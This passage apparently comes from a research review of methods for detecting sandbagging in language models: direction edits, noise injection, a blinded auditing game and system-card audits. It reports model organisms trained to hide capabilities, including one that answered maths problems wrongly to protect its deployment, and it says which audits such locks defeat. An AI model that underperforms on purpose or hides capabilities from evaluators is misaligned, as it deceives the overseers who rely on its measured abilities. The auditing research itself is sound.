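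h → h + (t − h · v)v, where t = h̄_honest · v

This works like mean ablation of a single direction, with the mean taken over honest runs. The researchers applied it at every token and measured the recovery:

R = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

If accuracy is 95% in honest runs, 5% in locked runs and 86% after the edit, recovery R is (86 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 0.9. High recovery is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because the edit only moves the residual stream along the same direction for every question and so can't supply the right answers itself.

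The causal model also predicts at which layers an edit will work. Suppose layers 10 to 14 write the signal and layer 21 reads it. An edit after layer 12 fails because layers 13 and 14 write the signal again. An edit after any layer from 14 to 20 works. An edit after layer 21 is too late because the answer is already in the residual stream along other directions. If some layers write the signal after an earlier layer has started to determine the answer, a single edit may not be enough.

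### How well the causal model predicts recovery

Tan and colleagues built 48 model organisms from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They chose the layer for each organism using 20 questions and measured recovery on 100 others. They counted a run as recovered if R was at least 0.7.

| Source of the sandbagging | Runs | Runs recovered by one edit | Median R in each of the three models |
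|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 3 | 3 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Fine-tuning, with a password for honest answers | 15 | 12 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a cue that says the model is under evaluation | 15 | 13 | 0.93–0.99 |
| A password lock plus circuit breaking | 15 | 0 | 0.01–0.05 |

In the first three rows, one edit recovered the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. When the researchers reused the same directions and layers on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the capability recovered in 25 of the 33 runs and the median recovery fell to 82%.

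The position of the layer that wrote most strongly along the direction had a correlation of 0.84 with the position of the best layer to edit, and in the median run the best layer was one later. An auditor who had the direction could therefore start near the layer with the strongest write instead of testing every layer.

The predicted end of the window is less reliable. Tan and colleagues estimated the layer at which the model's answer became final by checking where the activations of prompts with the same answer began to cluster, ignoring the sandbagging direction. But in 13 of the 28 recovered runs, at least one edit after that layer still worked. In three Mistral-7B runs, the only edits that worked came at least 11 layers after it. Either the estimate was wrong or the answer wasn't yet final at that layer, so an auditor shouldn't use it to rule out later layers.

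Editing more layers often reduced recovery. In 11 of the 33 runs, editing every layer in the upper two-thirds of the model recovered over 0.05 less than editing the selected layer alone. In two Qwen2.5-7B runs, recovery fell from about 1.0 to 0.44 and 0.57. The effects of the edits are not additive, and late edits may disturb an answer that an earlier edit had corrected.

By contrast, in each of the five runs that a single edit didn't recover, editing all those layers gave a higher recovery than one edit did. The recoveries were 0.16, 0.47, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.95. In the run that reached 0.95, layers were still writing the signal after the estimated point at which the model began to fix its answer, as the causal model predicts. Both a single edit and a joint one are worth trying.

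#### When the whole state changes

No single-layer edit recovered the hidden capability in any of the circuit-broken organisms. In these models, each layer in a middle band changes the whole internal state when the password is missing, so restoring one direction leaves most of the damage in place. An auditor who tried only single-layer edits could mistake such a model for one that lacks the capability.

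Tan and colleagues did recover these models with a second method, context grafting. They saved the keys and values that the attention heads computed from the password, then inserted them into every layer while the model processed a question without the password. This gave a recovery of 1.00, but they proved that the procedure is equivalent to including the password in the prompt, so it doesn't help an auditor who doesn't have the password.

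The password didn't have to be exact to recover the capability. Saved keys and values from two wrong passwords in the same format also gave a recovery of about 1.0. Removing the vertical bars around the correct password lowered recovery to between 0.6 and 0.7, and partial passwords recovered part of the capability. Guessing a password may therefore be easier than its length suggests, at least for locks like these.

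#### What an auditor would need

The method's main limitation is that it depends on paired honest and locked runs, which Tan and colleagues used to find the direction and set its honest value. An auditor who could already produce honest runs wouldn't need the edit to discover the capability, though the edit could still help locate the mechanism. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the right answers would be enough to construct an edit without an honest run.

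The organisms were also small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and were tested on harmless multiple-choice questions. Many would have looked suspicious from their answers alone. Without the password, the fine-tuned organisms chose the right answer at most 4% of the time, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model has to be able to identify the right answers to avoid them that consistently. Most of the reinforcement-learning organisms scored close to chance under the evaluation cue, but ten of the 15 did so by giving the same letter every time.

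### Contrasting evaluation with ordinary use

An auditor who suspects that a model underperforms only when it detects a test can ask the same questions twice, once framed as a test and once as an ordinary user's request, and compare the two cases. *Routing Subspaces* (2026) used this approach on models that the researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently under the two framings. The approach doesn't require a password, but the auditor has to guess what triggers the change.

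The direction is again a difference between averages, this time between ordinary-use and evaluation prompts. The edit is

h → h − λ(h · d)d

where d is the direction, scaled to length one. Setting λ to 1 ablates the direction, and setting it to 2 reverses the sign of the stream's component along it. Unlike Tan and colleagues' edit, this one doesn't insert an honest value.

The researchers applied the edit with λ = 2 to four neighbouring layers near the middle of each model. They measured the gap, which is the rate of a behaviour under ordinary use minus its rate under evaluation. The rate is accuracy for sandbagging, agreement with the user's stated view for sycophancy, and compliance for refusal. The table shows the gap before and after the edit.

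| Model | Sandbagging | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 → −0.01 | 0.50 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 → 0.15 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.61 → −0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.56 → 0.27 | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.80 → 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.26 |

The gap shrank substantially in 10 of the 12 cases. The refusal results are the least certain because each comes from only 28 pairs of questions, compared with 200 for sandbagging.

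A gap can also close because performance under ordinary use gets worse, so the auditor should check performance under both evaluation and ordinary use. In a larger sandbagging test of Gemma-2-2B, accuracy under evaluation rose from 16% to 46%, while accuracy under ordinary use barely changed, from 45% to 46%. Removing a random direction or applying the edit at layers outside the window left the gap almost unchanged.

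The results can be unstable. For sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B, editing layers 23 to 26 reduced the gap by only 0.01 in the main test but by 0.28 in a follow-up with 50 questions.

#### Why one layer was enough in one study but not the other

*Routing Subspaces* also replaced the attention outputs of four layers in the sandbagging Gemma-2-2B with those from the model before fine-tuning. Replacing one layer's output at a time recovered at most 35% of the lost accuracy, while replacing all four together recovered 94%. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that editing one layer is usually enough.

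The likely explanation is that resetting a direction of the residual stream after layer 17 overwrites everything that earlier layers wrote along it, whereas replacing the output of layer 17's attention stage removes only that layer's contribution. Suppose four layers each add 1 to a suppression signal, and the model sandbags whenever the total is at least 2. Ablating any one layer leaves a total of 3, so the model still sandbags. Setting the total to zero after the fourth layer stops the sandbagging.

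An auditor who ablates heads or layers one at a time could miss a suppressor that editing a single direction in the residual stream would reveal. Once such an edit reveals the suppressor, ablating several of the layers that write to that direction can help identify the components responsible.

It is unclear whether a gradient would reveal the direction. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction was nearly at right angles to the gradient of the gap, with a cosine of at most 0.07. But attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, so a large change along this direction could still produce a large estimate.

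### Adding noise without choosing components

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) avoids choosing components by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise usually lowers a model's score, but if it disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the capability, the score should rise.

They tested noise levels from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeated this five times with different random noise, and computed an improvement ratio:

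φ = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

The sandbagging models, which were either told to underperform or locked with a password, had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3. When the same models were trying to answer correctly, their ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. The ratio can exceed 1 even without sandbagging because the best of several hundred noisy models will sometimes beat the original by luck.

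The ratio also depends on the starting score. A model that starts at 5% can increase its score up to twentyfold, but one that starts at 66% can increase it only about 1.5-fold. A sandbagging model that imitates a reasonably capable one may therefore have a low ratio even if noise restores all of its hidden ability.

In the most realistic test, the system prompt encouraged Mistral Large to do its best, but the model came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well on arithmetic. It got only 20 of 30 maths problems right, and wrote in some of its reasoning that it was answering wrongly to protect its deployment. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right and didn't mention the note's incentives. This is good evidence of sandbagging, though the test had only 30 problems.

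Five repetitions at 100 noise levels produce 500 noisy models, and testing each on 200 prompts takes 100,000 runs. Ablating every head in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take about twice as many. This method can show an auditor that a model has a hidden capability, but not which components were suppressing it.

### A blinded test of methods for finding sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues tested detection methods in a game where a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to decide which ones were sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had trained them. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers based on Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such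 as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and read their activations. The rules barred training and gradient-based methods, so the game didn't test attribution patching. The team classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

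The table compares the main methods. The researchers examined learned features and noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probes | Scores clearly higher on many tasks | Failed to detect sandbagging | Double negatives raised Baobab's scores |
| SAE features | Some suspicious features | Some suspicious features | The original Llama model had a strong refusal feature on tasks where it didn't refuse |
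| Noise in the weights | Accuracy sometimes rose | Weak and inconsistent gains | Accuracy also rose with the password present |
| Training on one correct example | Recovered full performance | A 35-point gain on capture-the-flag, measured after the game | Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions |

The blue team trained classifiers, called deception probes, to distinguish activations on honest statements from those on dishonest ones. The probes' warning about Cedar was correct, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on it.

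Noise was much less effective here than in Tice and colleagues' experiments. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Tice and colleagues found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 in their own password-locked models, so a password doesn't explain the difference. The red team designed its models to fool auditors, which may have made the underperformance harder to disrupt.

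Training on a single correct example was the best method for recovering hidden performance. It raised the blue team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try it on the capture-the-flag tasks, where it would probably have exposed Oak's sandbagging.

A gain after training doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Oak improved by 35 points on capture-the-flag after training, although its password raised its score by only 13. Training can teach a model something useful about the task, such as how to format its answers or use the tools, which would also raise a benign model's score.

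The example also has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one hard science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks didn't reveal what it was hiding. For some dangerous capabilities, the auditor may not have a correct example to train on. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag to protect their own goals.

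Auditors who only need to know what a model can do should try training it before they search for a mechanism. If training reveals a capability, the trained copy may also provide the missing run in which the capability isn't hidden. The auditor could patch activations from that run into the original model and look for the layers where this restores the right answers. *Routing Subspaces* did something similar with a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Training may change more than the components that hide the capability, though, so the auditor would still have to ablate the candidate components in the original model.

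### Reading activations and intervening on them

A probe that detects deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) shows only that the activations contain that information. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it, an auditor has to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Routing Subspaces*, some MLP neurons in a sandbagging Gemma-2-2B changed along with the sandbagging but mostly did not cause it. Ablating the highest-ranked neurons reduced the gap by at most 1.25 percentage points, while editing the direction in the residual stream reduced it by 13 to 31 points in five other versions of the model. Taylor and colleagues suggest ablating suspicious SAE features, or steering with them, to test whether they matter, but left this for future work.

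Anthropic's published audits use both probing and inhibition. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, has separate sections on probing for evaluation awareness and on inhibiting it. The second section covers the effects of inhibition in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express in words, then suppressed the corresponding activations to test whether its behaviour changed.

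*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the same card, describes another tool for reading activations. Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe the activation at a single token in ordinary language. These descriptions can be made up, so the audit gave more weight to concepts that appeared repeatedly across tokens. Anthropic also added directions that represent emotions to the model's activations. Positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and negative ones made them less common. This shows that the directions can influence behaviour, but not that they caused it in the unedited model.

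These interventions change directions associated with a concept, whereas the methods in earlier sections rank heads, neurons or edges by their effect on a score. Suppressing evaluation awareness could reveal a capability that a model hides only when it recognises a test. It probably wouldn't help with a password lock like Cedar's, which hides the capability in ordinary use too, unless someone supplies the password.
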